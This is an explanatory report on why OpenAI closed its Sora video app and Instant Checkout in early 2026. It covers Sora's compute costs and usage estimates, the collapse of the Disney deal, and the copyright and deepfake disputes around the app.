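# OpenAI's product cuts of early 2026: Sora, ChatGPT checkout and the turn to business customers

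## What did OpenAI cut in early 2026, and what did it keep?

In March 2026 OpenAI, the American company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, gave up two consumer products it had launched six months earlier. One was the Sora app, in which people made and shared short AI-generated videos. The other was Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States pay a merchant without leaving a ChatGPT conversation. News outlets reported the same month that OpenAI's executives had told staff to concentrate on coding tools and business customers. On 31 March the company closed a $122 billion funding round.

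### How OpenAI earned and spent its money

In January, OpenAI's finance chief listed the company's sources of income in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). They were subscriptions for individuals and workplace teams, fees from developers, and advertising and commerce, which would help pay for a free version of ChatGPT. Developers pay to use OpenAI's models in their own software through an interface called the API, and their bills rise with use.

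By the end of March, OpenAI (2026) reported revenue of $2 billion a month, more than 40% of it from business customers. The company expected business revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of the year. OpenAI had begun showing ads on 9 February, and within six weeks they were bringing in more than $100 million in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). That was less than half of one per cent of the company's total annualised revenue of about $24 billion.

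The largest costs come from compute, the chips and data-centre time needed to train and run AI models. OpenAI pays to train a model before the model earns anything, then pays for inference, which means running the trained model, every time somebody types a question. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* contrasts chatbot companies, which pay for each new user's questions, with social media companies, which can add users cheaply.

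Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users and a little over 50 million subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen users. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users and about $4 billion on free ones. In *An Eye on OpenAI*, Rolfes (2026), an analyst at the investment-data firm PitchBook, put the cost of free users lower, at about $2.9 billion, and noted that OpenAI had published no number of its own. Advertising had barely started to recover that cost.

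They were not the main reason for the company's losses, though. The blogger Ed Zitron, who obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, reported revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). The operating loss (the costs of running the business minus its revenue) was $20.92 billion. Research and development alone cost $19.18 billion. Revenue had grown from $3.7 billion in 2024, as Garfinkle (2026) noted in *Fortune*, but spending had grown by more.

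Both money and compute constrained OpenAI. Friar called compute the scarcest resource in AI and wrote that OpenAI would have grown faster with more of it, even though its capacity had risen from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025 (the industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw). Besides running up bills, a product that earned little and used many chips took up capacity that could have served paying customers or trained the next model. OpenAI faced this constraint when it made its decision on Sora, which used a lot of compute.

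### The events of March 2026

- **4–6 March.** The technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was retreating from selling goods directly in ChatGPT. A company spokesperson then told Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication, that "Instant Checkout is moving to Apps", meaning programs that retailers build to run inside ChatGPT. Analysts dated the removal of the feature to 4 March in Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*.
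- **11 March.** The Information followed with a report that retailers' own apps would now be the centre of OpenAI's shopping plans. A spokesperson's explanation, which appears in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Moves Commerce Focus to Brand-Owned ChatGPT Apps*, was that merchants would gain more control.
- **12–19 March.** OpenAI was still improving Sora. It added longer videos and higher resolution to the Sora API on 12 March and an editor to the app and website on 19 March, according to TechInformed.
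- **16 March.** The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders were finalising a change of strategy in favour of coding and business users. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, had previewed it to staff the week before. As Reuters' *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (2026) relayed the story, executives were still deciding which areas to give lower priority and expected to tell staff in the coming weeks.
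- **24 March.** OpenAI announced the end of Sora and, separately, a new approach to shopping. Friar confirmed on television the same day that the company was seeking more money from investors. The sum was about $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026), and would take the round past $120 billion.
- **26 March.** The company said it would extend its advertising trial to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, in an update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.
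- **31 March.** The funding round closed at a valuation of $852 billion. Most of the money came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, as reporters set out in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

The retreat from checkout became public more than a week before the Journal's report on strategy, so it cannot have been a response to that report, though both may have come out of the same internal review. A column in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* treats the checkout decision as the start of the refocusing. OpenAI shipped a new editor for Sora five days before announcing Sora's closure, which suggests that the decision was made late or that few people in the company knew about it.

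### Shopping without OpenAI's checkout

OpenAI stopped taking payment for purchases in ChatGPT but kept helping users shop. On 24 March it expanded what it calls product discovery, which means helping users find and compare goods. OpenAI said in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that users could now browse products as pictures, upload a photograph to find similar items, and see prices, reviews and features side by side. The new features went to both free users and subscribers that week.

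OpenAI also kept the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the technical standard behind the feature, which it developed with the payments company Stripe. The protocol originally carried customers' orders from ChatGPT to merchants. OpenAI extended it so that retailers could send ChatGPT their catalogues and promotions. Target, Best Buy and The Home Depot were among those already doing so.

Shoppers could still make some purchases inside ChatGPT. Walmart launched an app there on the same day, with its own payment system and loyalty scheme. Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, opened the merchant's store in a browser window within ChatGPT. In both cases the retailer's checkout had replaced OpenAI's. OpenAI said it made the change because the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough.

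### The end of Sora in all its forms

Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI was closing the Sora iPhone app, the Sora website and the API through which developers generated video. The usual shorthand understates this cut. Many people knew Sora as a phone app, and OpenAI addressed its farewell message on social media to the app's users. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the API's last day.

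OpenAI also abandoned its plan to add video generation to ChatGPT, Field (2026) reported in The Verge's *Why OpenAI killed Sora*. The feature would have reached a far larger audience there than the app ever had. Disney, which had agreed to license its characters for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, understood the closure to cover more than the app. In a statement quoted in AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), it said it respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business". OpenAI confirmed that the partnership was ending, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

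OpenAI stopped selling video but continued some of the research behind it. A spokesperson said the Sora team would keep working on world simulation, an attempt to build models that reproduce how physical scenes behave, and would direct that work towards robotics. OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT's image generator would also stay (*OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*).

OpenAI kept its subscriptions and the rest of its API, and was about to expand its advertising trial abroad. Codex, its coding agent (a program that writes and changes software on a user's instructions), had more than two million weekly users, five times as many as three months before. Altman quickly denied rumours that the company would drop its planned hardware device as it had its shopping feature. On 31 March OpenAI said it was building a "superapp", a single product combining ChatGPT, Codex, web browsing and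 other agents.

Consumers still provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue at this point, despite its turn to business customers. In January, Friar had named advertising and purchases as the two ways to earn money from free users. The company was expanding advertising but had withdrawn from handling purchases.

### What OpenAI said, and what leaked

There is little dispute about what OpenAI closed. The company announced its decisions but explained them only briefly. A spokesperson told CBS News that, on Sora, the company was making trade-offs in how it used compute and prioritizing the most valuable uses. For the checkout decision, OpenAI cited flexibility. It did not mention its losses, its rivals or a stock-market listing in either statement.

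Much of what outsiders know about those motives comes from leaks and unnamed sources of varying quality. Simo's warning to staff about "side quests", meaning projects that distracted from the main business, is among the better-supported reports. The Journal saw her remarks, which also appear in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*, and CNBC separately obtained a partial transcript of a staff meeting. Reuters could not verify the Journal's account at the time, but there is good reason to trust the general message because two newsrooms worked from written versions.

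The evidence on a stock-market listing was weaker. CNBC relied on one unnamed source when it reported that OpenAI might list by the fourth quarter of 2026, and it warned that the timing could change, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications*. The Journal nonetheless presented the closure of Sora as one of several steps ahead of a possible listing, in a passage reproduced in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026). The link is plausible because a company preparing to sell shares has an obvious reason to drop unprofitable products, but it is the Journal's interpretation, and OpenAI did not state it when announcing the closure.

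Chief executive Sam Altman told staff by email that OpenAI would wind down every product using its video models, according to the Journal's report as summarised in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says it’s pulling the plug on Sora* (2026). OpenAI later published closing dates for the Sora app, website and API, which supports the report. Disney's team reportedly learned of the closure half an hour after a joint working meeting on Sora, but no later events confirm this. The account rests on one anonymous person, quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora* (2026), who called the episode "a big rug-pull".

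The leaked 2025 accounts are a better guide to OpenAI's finances than anything the company said in March, because they were audited and Zitron reported that the Financial Times had independently verified them. They show that OpenAI was under heavy financial pressure. But they cover the whole company for a year that ended before the cuts, so they don't show how much that pressure influenced the decisions to close Sora and hand checkout back to the merchants. OpenAI's own explanations also call for some caution, because it gave them in the week before it closed the largest funding round in its history, when it had every reason to present the cuts as a matter of focus.

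## What was Sora, and what did it cost to run?

OpenAI said it closed Sora to make better use of its compute. The strength of that explanation depends on how much compute Sora used and how many people it served. The company declined to share usage data when Forbes asked in November 2025, so most of the available figures are outsiders' estimates. The best-known figure for Sora's losses came from an anonymous source.

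### From research preview to social app

OpenAI first showed Sora, a model that turned written descriptions into short, realistic videos, as a research preview in February 2024. It released a faster version, Sora Turbo, on a separate website on 9 December 2024. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could make up to 50 low-resolution videos a month at no extra charge, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan could make ten times as many. Clips could last up to 20 seconds. At the release, OpenAI admitted that the model often got physics wrong and said it was "still working to make the technology affordable for everyone".

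The Sora 2 model followed on 30 September 2025 and could generate speech and sound effects along with the picture. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) illustrates the improvement with a missed basketball shot. In earlier models' videos the ball might jump into the hoop anyway, but in Sora 2's it would bounce off the backboard.

OpenAI built a social iPhone app around the new model. Users typed a description, received a ten-second clip, and could post it to a feed where others could "remix" it into their own versions. The feed favoured videos from people the user followed and videos likely to prompt the user to make their own. OpenAI said it was not trying to maximise the time people spent on the feed.

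OpenAI expected the app to stand out because users could put themselves and their friends into videos. It called this feature "cameo" at launch and "characters" later. To appear in a video, a user made one short recording by following on-screen instructions, and the app used it to verify their identity and capture their face and voice. The user could then appear in any scene and decide who else could use their likeness. The app did not accept ordinary photographs of people as a starting point, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), so the recording was the approved way to put a real person's face in a video.

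At first the app was invitation-only and available only in the United States and Canada. It was free, with limits that OpenAI described as generous but dependent on compute. The company's only stated plan for making money was to charge for extra videos if demand exceeded its capacity, and it did so within about a month. The free allowance was then 30 videos a day, and ten more cost about $4, according to Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*. Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, wrote on 30 October that the economics were "completely unsustainable" and that OpenAI did not have enough chips to keep the free allowance so high.

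By March 2026, free users could make about five videos a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That was a sixth of the October allowance. Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, could make a limited number of 15-second clips. Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could use Sora 2 Pro, a stronger model that made sharper clips of up to 25 seconds.

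### Why a video takes so much computing

A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one pass through the model, so a 300-word answer takes around 400 passes. A video contains far more data. At 24 frames a second, a ten-second clip has 240 frames. Each frame has about 920,000 pixels at the resolution Plus subscribers received, so the whole clip has more than 220 million. Video models compress this data before they work on it, but the compressed version is still much larger than a page of text.

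The model also has to make the frames fit together. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Sora used a design called a diffusion transformer and treated the clip as one continuous block of space and time instead of drawing one frame after another. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture emerges. It processes the entire clip at every step, and commonly takes dozens of steps.

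Within each step, a basic transformer compares every piece of the clip with every other piece. This helps keep a face the same in the ninth second as in the first. It also makes long videos especially expensive to generate, because doubling the length doubles the number of pieces and roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

Many finished clips are wasted. The user may dislike the result and try again, or a filter may block the video for breaking the rules, but the chips have already done the work. Developers using the API paid ten cents a second for the standard Sora 2 model. *Sora 2 Costs Ten Cents a Second* (2026) cites advice from the software company Activepieces to multiply that price by the number of attempts. A developer who discarded two ten-second clips for every one kept would pay $3 for a usable clip. In the free app, OpenAI paid for the discarded clips itself.

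OpenAI charged developers far more for video than for text. They paid about $10 for 750,000 words from GPT-5, the company's main text model in late 2025, so a 300-word answer cost them less than half a cent. A ten-second Sora 2 clip cost them $1, about 250 times as much. A difference that large probably reflects higher running costs, although prices don't have to follow costs.

The app's design raised the cost of running it. Nearly all users made a video on their first day, and 70% made one when they came back, according to Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. On most social networks, people mainly watch, and those who post have filmed the videos themselves. The Sora team steered people towards making videos rather than watching them, and the more it succeeded, the more compute the app used.

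### How many people used the app?

The app-tracking firm Appfigures estimated that the Sora app was downloaded 627,000 times on iPhones and iPads in its first seven days, slightly more than ChatGPT's 606,000 in its first week. Gülen (2025), in *Sora’s invite-only launch was almost as big as ChatGPT’s public one*, also reported that Sora topped the US App Store by its third day, even though people needed an invitation. Forbes (2025) gave a higher first-week figure of one million downloads.

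Downloads peaked in November and then fell quickly. The monthly figures below come from Appfigures, via Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*, and from its competitor Sensor Tower, via *OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown Exposed* (2026) by King of Computer Media, a Taiwanese technology site.

| Month | Appfigures (millions) | Sensor Tower (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.5 | – |
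| October 2025 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| November 2025 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| December 2025 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| January 2026 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| February 2026 | – | 1.4 |
| March 2026 (incomplete) | – | 1.1 |

Sensor Tower's totals are nearly twice as high as Appfigures' in the busiest months. The figures credited to Appfigures also conflict with each other. Forbes cited the firm for four million downloads by the end of October, but the monthly numbers add up to three million. The exact totals are uncertain, but both firms' figures show downloads falling by more than 60% between November and January.

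Download counts don't measure how many people kept using the app. The figure most often quoted after the closure, from a Wall Street Journal report, was a fall from about one million users to under 500,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* refers only to "users", but Kotaku, summarising the same report, specified daily users.

The estimate almost certainly came from Similarweb, a firm that measures traffic to websites and apps. King of Computer Media credited Similarweb with it, but that site has errors elsewhere, such as dating Sora's debut to late 2023. An article by Eseandre Mordi is better evidence. It describes a Similarweb chart with the same peak of roughly one million daily users in early November. The chart covered iPhone and Android users worldwide, so it left out anyone who used only the website.

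According to Mordi, daily use settled at around 750,000 from mid-November to early December, so it fell below 500,000 later than some summaries imply. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, for instance, reports that the number fell by more than half "soon" after the peak.

Other measures give very different totals. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) reported Sensor Tower's estimate that the app had 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026. Fast Company Middle East cited an unnamed third party's estimate of a little over a million weekly users earlier in the year. Both figures are tiny compared with ChatGPT's audience. They come from different methods and can't be combined with much confidence, but together they suggest that most users opened the app only occasionally.

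### Did Sora cost $15 million a day or $1 million?

Two days after OpenAI announced the closure, PetaPixel's column *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) stated as fact that Sora had cost $15 million a day to run. Within days the Journal reported that Sora "was losing roughly a million dollars a day" (quoted by Kotaku), a much lower figure that it attributed to one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

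The higher figure goes back to a Forbes article of 10 November 2025. People often describe it as an analyst's estimate, but the analyst supplied only the cost of a single video. Forbes worked out the rest as follows:

1. Deepak Mathivanan of the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald assumed that a ten-second video took about 40 minutes of chip time in total, for example four chips working for ten minutes each. Renting a chip cost just under $2 an hour, which gave about $1.30 a video.
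2. Forbes estimated that the app had 4.5 million users. On the advice of an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, it assumed that a quarter of them posted ten videos a day each, or 11.3 million videos in all.
3. Multiplying the two gave nearly $15 million a day, or about $5.4 billion a year.

Forbes wrote that OpenAI "could be" spending "as much as" this sum, and warned that chip prices, efficiency and user numbers were all changing. Later writers tended to leave out those warnings.

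The cost per video is plausible. The SemiAnalysis analyst thought it reasonable, though he said it depended on how often people used the more demanding Sora models. It also falls between the $1 OpenAI charged developers for a ten-second Sora 2 clip and the $3 it charged for one from Sora 2 Pro. Forbes assumed that these prices roughly matched OpenAI's costs, and the comparison is useful only if they did.

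The number of videos is much harder to believe. It would require 1.1 million people to post ten videos every day, when Similarweb estimated that only about one million people even opened the app on its best days. Forbes's 4.5 million "users" is close to the four million downloads it reported by the end of October, so the calculation seems to count nearly everyone who had installed the app as an active user. If a million daily users had made three videos each, the bill would have been about $4 million a day. Forbes left out blocked videos and unposted drafts, which would raise the cost, but there would have to be several times as many of them as posted videos to bring the total up to Forbes's estimate.

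The table shows what each daily figure would require at $1.30 and 40 minutes of chip time per video.

| | $1 million a day | $15 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Videos made each day | about 770,000 | about 11.5 million |
| Videos per user, with 500,000 daily users | 1.5 | 23 |
| Chips running around the clock | about 21,000 | about 320,000 |

By early 2026, daily users had fallen below 500,000, and free users could make only about five videos a day. The higher figure would have required an average of 23 videos per user, and therefore an implausible number of subscribers making many videos a day. An average of one or two is plausible.

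The number of chips Sora used affects how plausible OpenAI's stated reason for closing it is. A common type of AI data-centre chip at the time drew about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. If Sora used such chips, 320,000 of them would have taken up nearly a quarter of the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI reported for 2025, while 21,000 would have taken up less than 2%. If the lower figure is right, closing Sora freed a useful number of chips but did little to relieve a company-wide shortage.

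The Journal's figure is the better guide to Sora's last months because it fits what is known about usage and came from someone who apparently had inside knowledge. However, that person is a single anonymous source, and the accounts that quote the figure don't date it. The two figures also measure different things. Forbes estimated the total cost of making the videos during the initial surge in interest, while the Journal's source described a loss, which is costs minus revenue.

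Sora's revenue is hard to determine. Users had spent about $1.4 million in the app, according to Neowin. *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, from the law firm Hughes Hubbard, gave a range of $1.4 million to $2.1 million over the app's lifetime. Even the top of that range is only about $12,000 a day. But *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* attributes most of Sora's revenue to ChatGPT subscriptions, which those totals don't appear to include. The size of Sora's loss therefore depends on how much of a $20 subscription OpenAI would credit to it.

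### What did each user cost?

A loss of $1 million a day spread over 500,000 daily users comes to $2 per user per day, or about $60 a month. Plus subscribers paid a third of that, which also had to cover their use of ChatGPT, and users on the free plan paid no subscription.

This calculation exaggerates the cost of serving a typical user, because the people who opened the app were not all the same from day to day. Subscriptions are monthly, so monthly users make a fairer comparison. Spreading $30 million over the 4.7 million people who used the app in March gives about $6.40 each. The $60 figure is closer to the cost of serving somebody who used Sora every day.

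Averages also understate the cost of the heaviest users. At $1.30 a video, a user who made all 30 free videos a day in October would have cost OpenAI nearly $1,200 over a month. The later limit of five a day lowered that maximum to about $195. Selling extra videos did not solve the problem, since a pack of ten for $4 brought in 40 cents a video, less than a third of the estimated cost.

It is also unclear what the Journal's source counted in the loss. If it included staff, moderation, the website, the API or the training of new models, the cost of serving each app user was lower than these figures. But a loss is costs minus revenue, so the full cost of running Sora was higher than $1 million a day.

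OpenAI could have reduced the loss by tightening the limits again or charging everyone. But the app was meant to get people making videos, and either change would have discouraged them when its audience was already shrinking.

### How did Sora compare with its rivals?

By the time of the closure, the Sora 2 Pro model ranked 19th on the text-to-video leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The leaderboard ranks models by people's votes between pairs of clips made from the same description. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* placed Sora well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. The ranking measures only the quality of the clips, not the feed or the cameo feature, which were supposed to make the app different.

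The Sora app also had fewer users than Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Kling averaged 7.8 million monthly users in March, compared with Sora's 4.7 million, according to Sensor Tower estimates published by Bloomberg. Kling was already ahead before OpenAI announced the closure.

King of Computer Media blamed part of Sora's decline on Seedance 2, a stronger video model that ByteDance released in early February. Sora's monthly downloads had already fallen by about two thirds before then, so Seedance 2 probably didn't start the decline, though better competitors may have made a recovery less likely. Trevor Harries-Jones, a director of the Render Network Foundation, told reporters that a video model that isn't the best at anything struggles to attract a large audience.

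To catch up, OpenAI would probably have had to pay to train another video model while still paying to run the existing one. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the Sora team wanted a new model for the planned ChatGPT video feature, but the high cost of training it led the company to give up on video.

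## How was Sora closed, and who was affected?

*The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, gives the most detailed account of the decision to close Sora. It also reports that Sora was losing a million dollars a day. The closure affected the app's users, developers who had built on the API, the Sora team, and Disney.

### The model OpenAI decided not to train

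By the end of 2025, use of the app had stopped growing, and executives were watching spending more closely ahead of a possible stock-market listing. The Sora team was about to start training the new video model planned for ChatGPT. Video models are far more expensive to train than text models because they have to learn how whole scenes move and change. OpenAI estimated the cost and cancelled the training run.

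That left Sora without an obvious future, because the app was already losing users and ChatGPT would no longer offer it a larger audience.

OpenAI also needed the chips more urgently for coding and business products that would run on a new model, code-named Spud, which was weeks from completion. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the company had moved Sora's chips to Spud before it announced the closure. Jin and Toonkel wrote only that OpenAI needed to free up capacity, so the order of events is uncertain.

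The number of chips the closure freed is also unknown. The earlier estimate of about 21,000 includes only the chips needed to make users' videos. The Sora team used others for research, and the cancelled model would have needed more. The closure therefore probably saved more compute than the app's running costs suggest. An internal dashboard showed OpenAI's researchers how the company divided its chips among teams, and Sora's share surprised some of them. They pointed out that video made little money and did nothing to improve the company's language models. Thurrott (2026) quotes an earlier Journal report that staff had also seen little evidence of demand for the app.

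### Altman's role and the official explanation

Sam Altman had been one of Sora's main supporters. He compared the app's launch to ChatGPT's, let users put his face in their videos and worked on the Disney agreement with Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive. When Meta tried to hire Bill Peebles in 2025, OpenAI gave him a raise to keep him, and soon afterwards he took charge of building the app.

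Altman told staff on 24 March that Sora would close. In a note to employees, he praised their willingness to make "difficult trade-offs". Published accounts don't establish who first proposed the closure, but Altman later described it as one of the hard decisions about resources that a chief executive has to make.

Altman gave his fullest explanation to the journalist Laurie Segall on her podcast *Mostly Human*, his first interview after the closure. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* quotes him comparing the decision to one OpenAI made around the time of GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The company had then stopped several promising projects, including robotics, to concentrate on language models. Altman said the next generation of models and agents required the same focus, and that he had not expected this three or six months earlier. "It's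 always about compute," he said. He also called the decision a close one, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI, Disney*.

This matches the explanation the company gave reporters in March. Axios, citing The Information, reported that Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and security on the day of the announcement to spend more time raising money and securing data centres. Insiders and official statements both give compute as the main reason, although much of the inside information came from people who may have heard this from management.

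Few people at OpenAI seem to have known that Sora would be closed. *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*, BusinessWorld's longer version of the Reuters story, reported that executives had debated Sora's future for some time, but that some of the Sora team were surprised to learn of the decision on the morning of the announcement. OpenAI had published a post about Sora's safety standards only the day before. It had also begun testing a version for companies, and was weeks away from being able to license its video tools to Hollywood studios. Senior executives therefore seem more likely to have kept the discussion to themselves than to have made the decision overnight.

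The Sora team's new work on robotics is related to its old work, because a robot needs to predict how objects will move when it pushes or lifts them, and a video model has to learn something similar to make a convincing clip. Altman described robotics to staff as a longer-term bet. The team moved from a product that was losing money to research that might not earn any for years but didn't require OpenAI to generate videos for the public every day. Peebles left, and by September he was starting his own video company.

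### What happened to users' videos?

OpenAI announced the closure without giving dates. It then gave users of the app and website until 26 April, about a month after the announcement, and developers until 24 September, exactly six months after it. Developers needed longer because they had built Sora into their own products. OpenAI had no other video model, so developers who wanted to keep generating video had to switch to another company's.

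At first OpenAI told users to save their work before the app closed, either by downloading items one at a time or by exporting everything. It had not decided whether they could export anything afterwards, according to the instructions quoted in 80 Level's *Sora Was Reportedly Costing OpenAI $1 Million Per Day*. But OpenAI's help page still offered an export in August, four months after the app closed. Users could request their files on a special page and receive an email when the files were ready.

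OpenAI said it would permanently delete all data connected with a person's use of Sora after any final export period. It promised to email users before such a period began but did not commit to offering one. The help page gave no date for the deletion, so anyone who put off exporting risked losing their videos.

People who had bought credits for extra videos could spend them on coding with Codex, which was of little use to those who had joined to make comic clips with friends. OpenAI referred users who wanted refunds to its ordinary procedure for ChatGPT subscriptions.

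The app and website closed on schedule, and OpenAI has since added a notice to its Sora 2 launch page directing visitors to ChatGPT's image generator. Press reports in October described the Sora model as out of service, so the API appears to have closed on schedule too.

### The Disney agreement

Disney and OpenAI announced their three-year agreement in December 2025. It made Disney the first major company to license its content to Sora. The agreement would have let users make short videos with any of more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, along with their costumes, vehicles and settings. The licence covered animated, masked and creature characters, such as Darth Vader, but no actors' faces or voices.

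Under the agreement, Disney also planned to show a selection of Sora users' videos on its streaming service, Disney+, and ChatGPT's image generator would be able to draw the same characters. Disney would become a major OpenAI customer, building products with its API and giving ChatGPT to employees.

Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price. Bloomberg reported that the deal consisted entirely of warrants, with no cash licence fee. In effect, this would have let OpenAI, which was short of cash, use characters such as Mickey Mouse without paying cash for them, and Disney would have gained if OpenAI's shares rose in value.

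Disney said in its announcement that the companies still had to negotiate definitive agreements and obtain board approval, but they continued to prepare. Iger told investors in February that Sora videos would soon appear on Disney+. Disney also expected to introduce the company version of Sora as early as the spring. It was meant for work ranging from marketing campaigns to special effects, with safeguards that kept the material private from OpenAI.

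Accounts of how Disney learned of the closure differ:

- Disney's team heard on the evening of Monday 23 March, soon after its working meeting with OpenAI, according to Reuters' source.
- Jin and Toonkel reported that many Disney executives had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement, which came on Tuesday.
- Altman said he had warned both Iger and his successor, Josh D'Amaro, in advance. He recalled that D'Amaro's first words to him were "I get it".

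These accounts are compatible if they concern different people. Altman may have spoken to the two chief executives while their staff knew nothing, much as he seems to have done within OpenAI. The published extracts from his interview don't show how much warning he gave the chief executives. The people working on the project had less than a day's notice by either account.

Disney replied politely in public, saying it appreciated the "constructive collaboration" and would keep working with AI platforms that respected creators' rights. It had little reason to start a public quarrel. Two people told Reuters that the deal had never closed and that no money had changed hands, and a separate source told Axios the same.

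Michael Traube, a lawyer quoted by Hughes Hubbard, suggested that the investment might already have been failing. He noted that Disney was absent from OpenAI's latest funding round and speculated that OpenAI had deliberately delayed the paperwork. The companies had gone more than three months without completing the deal, but Iger's remarks in February, the planned spring launch and the meeting on the eve of the announcement all suggest that Disney still expected it to go ahead.

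Disney's $1 billion investment would not have changed Sora's economics much. At a million dollars a day, Sora would have lost about $1.1 billion over the three-year agreement, before the cost of training any new model. The investment was also less than 1% of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised that month. The greater risk for OpenAI was losing Disney as a business customer, the kind it was trying to attract. A source told TheWrap that the companies were reconsidering Disney's plans to use the API and ChatGPT.

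OpenAI and Disney kept talking. Altman said OpenAI was working hard to find another project with Disney, but Jin and Toonkel called the relationship "effectively dormant" and reported that Disney was discussing AI tools with more than a dozen other partners.

The closure came about a week after D'Amaro took over at Disney. Disney's shares fell by more than 4% over that week, according to *Disney CEO's no good, very bad week* (Bove, 2026). It isn't possible to say how much of the fall was due to Sora, because Epic Games, the Fortnite maker in which Disney had invested $1.5 billion, announced 1,000 redundancies on the same day as the closure, and Disney's ABC network had just cancelled a finished season of *The Bachelorette*.

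### Did copyright and deepfake disputes end Sora?

OpenAI's explanation left out six months of complaints about what people made with Sora. Axios argued that closing it removed "an entire category of copyright and safety exposure" before a stock-market listing. A company selling shares has to describe its legal risks to investors. OpenAI already faced lawsuits from families who blamed ChatGPT for their relatives' self-harm, so it would have had a motive to drop another legal risk without saying so.

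The first dispute was over copyright. OpenAI launched the app with an opt-out policy, under which the owners of films and characters had to ask the company to exclude their work. Users were soon making videos of well-known characters, such as SpongeBob SquarePants cooking illegal drugs. Within a week of the launch, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, demanded "immediate and decisive action". MPA (2025) insisted that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job, not the studios'. MPR News (2025) quoted Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, who objected that rights holders could not realistically find every use of their material.

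OpenAI gave way quickly. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised rights holders more detailed control over their characters, including the power to forbid their use completely. He compared the new system to the one for people's faces, which required permission first. Legal experts had predicted lawsuits if the original policy stayed, according to Cartoon Brew.

The second dispute was over videos of dead people. The cameo feature gave living people control over their likeness, but it required a recording that a dead person can't make. Users put Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers into absurd scenes. In one popular joke, King announced that he had a dream about a new season of Fortnite. OpenAI removed King's likeness after his estate complained. AP (2026) reported that the company restricted videos of public figures only after protests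 from families and the actors' union.

Realistic fakes were harder to deal with, because a video that infringes nobody's copyright can still mislead people. In *OpenAI Closing Its One-Stop AI Slop Shop Sora Is a Cautionary Tale*, Barrington and Farid (2026), who specialise in detecting faked media, blamed Sora for a wave of false war footage and cited a fabricated attack in Gaza. Such videos also make real ones easier to dismiss. Once everyone knows that footage is easy to fake, a guilty person can claim that genuine evidence was made by AI, which researchers call the "liar's dividend".

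OpenAI put a moving, visible watermark on downloaded videos and attached a digital record of their origin. It told WBUR (2025) that it also had internal systems to recognise videos made with Sora. The record of origin helps viewers only if the site showing the video reads it and displays a label, so these measures depended partly on other companies. Barrington and Farid therefore asked social media companies to label AI videos and let users filter them out. They also asked AI companies to add invisible watermarks.

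OpenAI's staff had anticipated some of these problems. When the company showed them the app in late September 2025, some worried that a social network designed to hold people's attention would damage OpenAI's brand, and others worried about safety. A former engineer disagreed, telling Michigan Public (2025) that people already couldn't tell real from fake online and that this was no reason to leave the market to others.

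### Why cost is the better explanation

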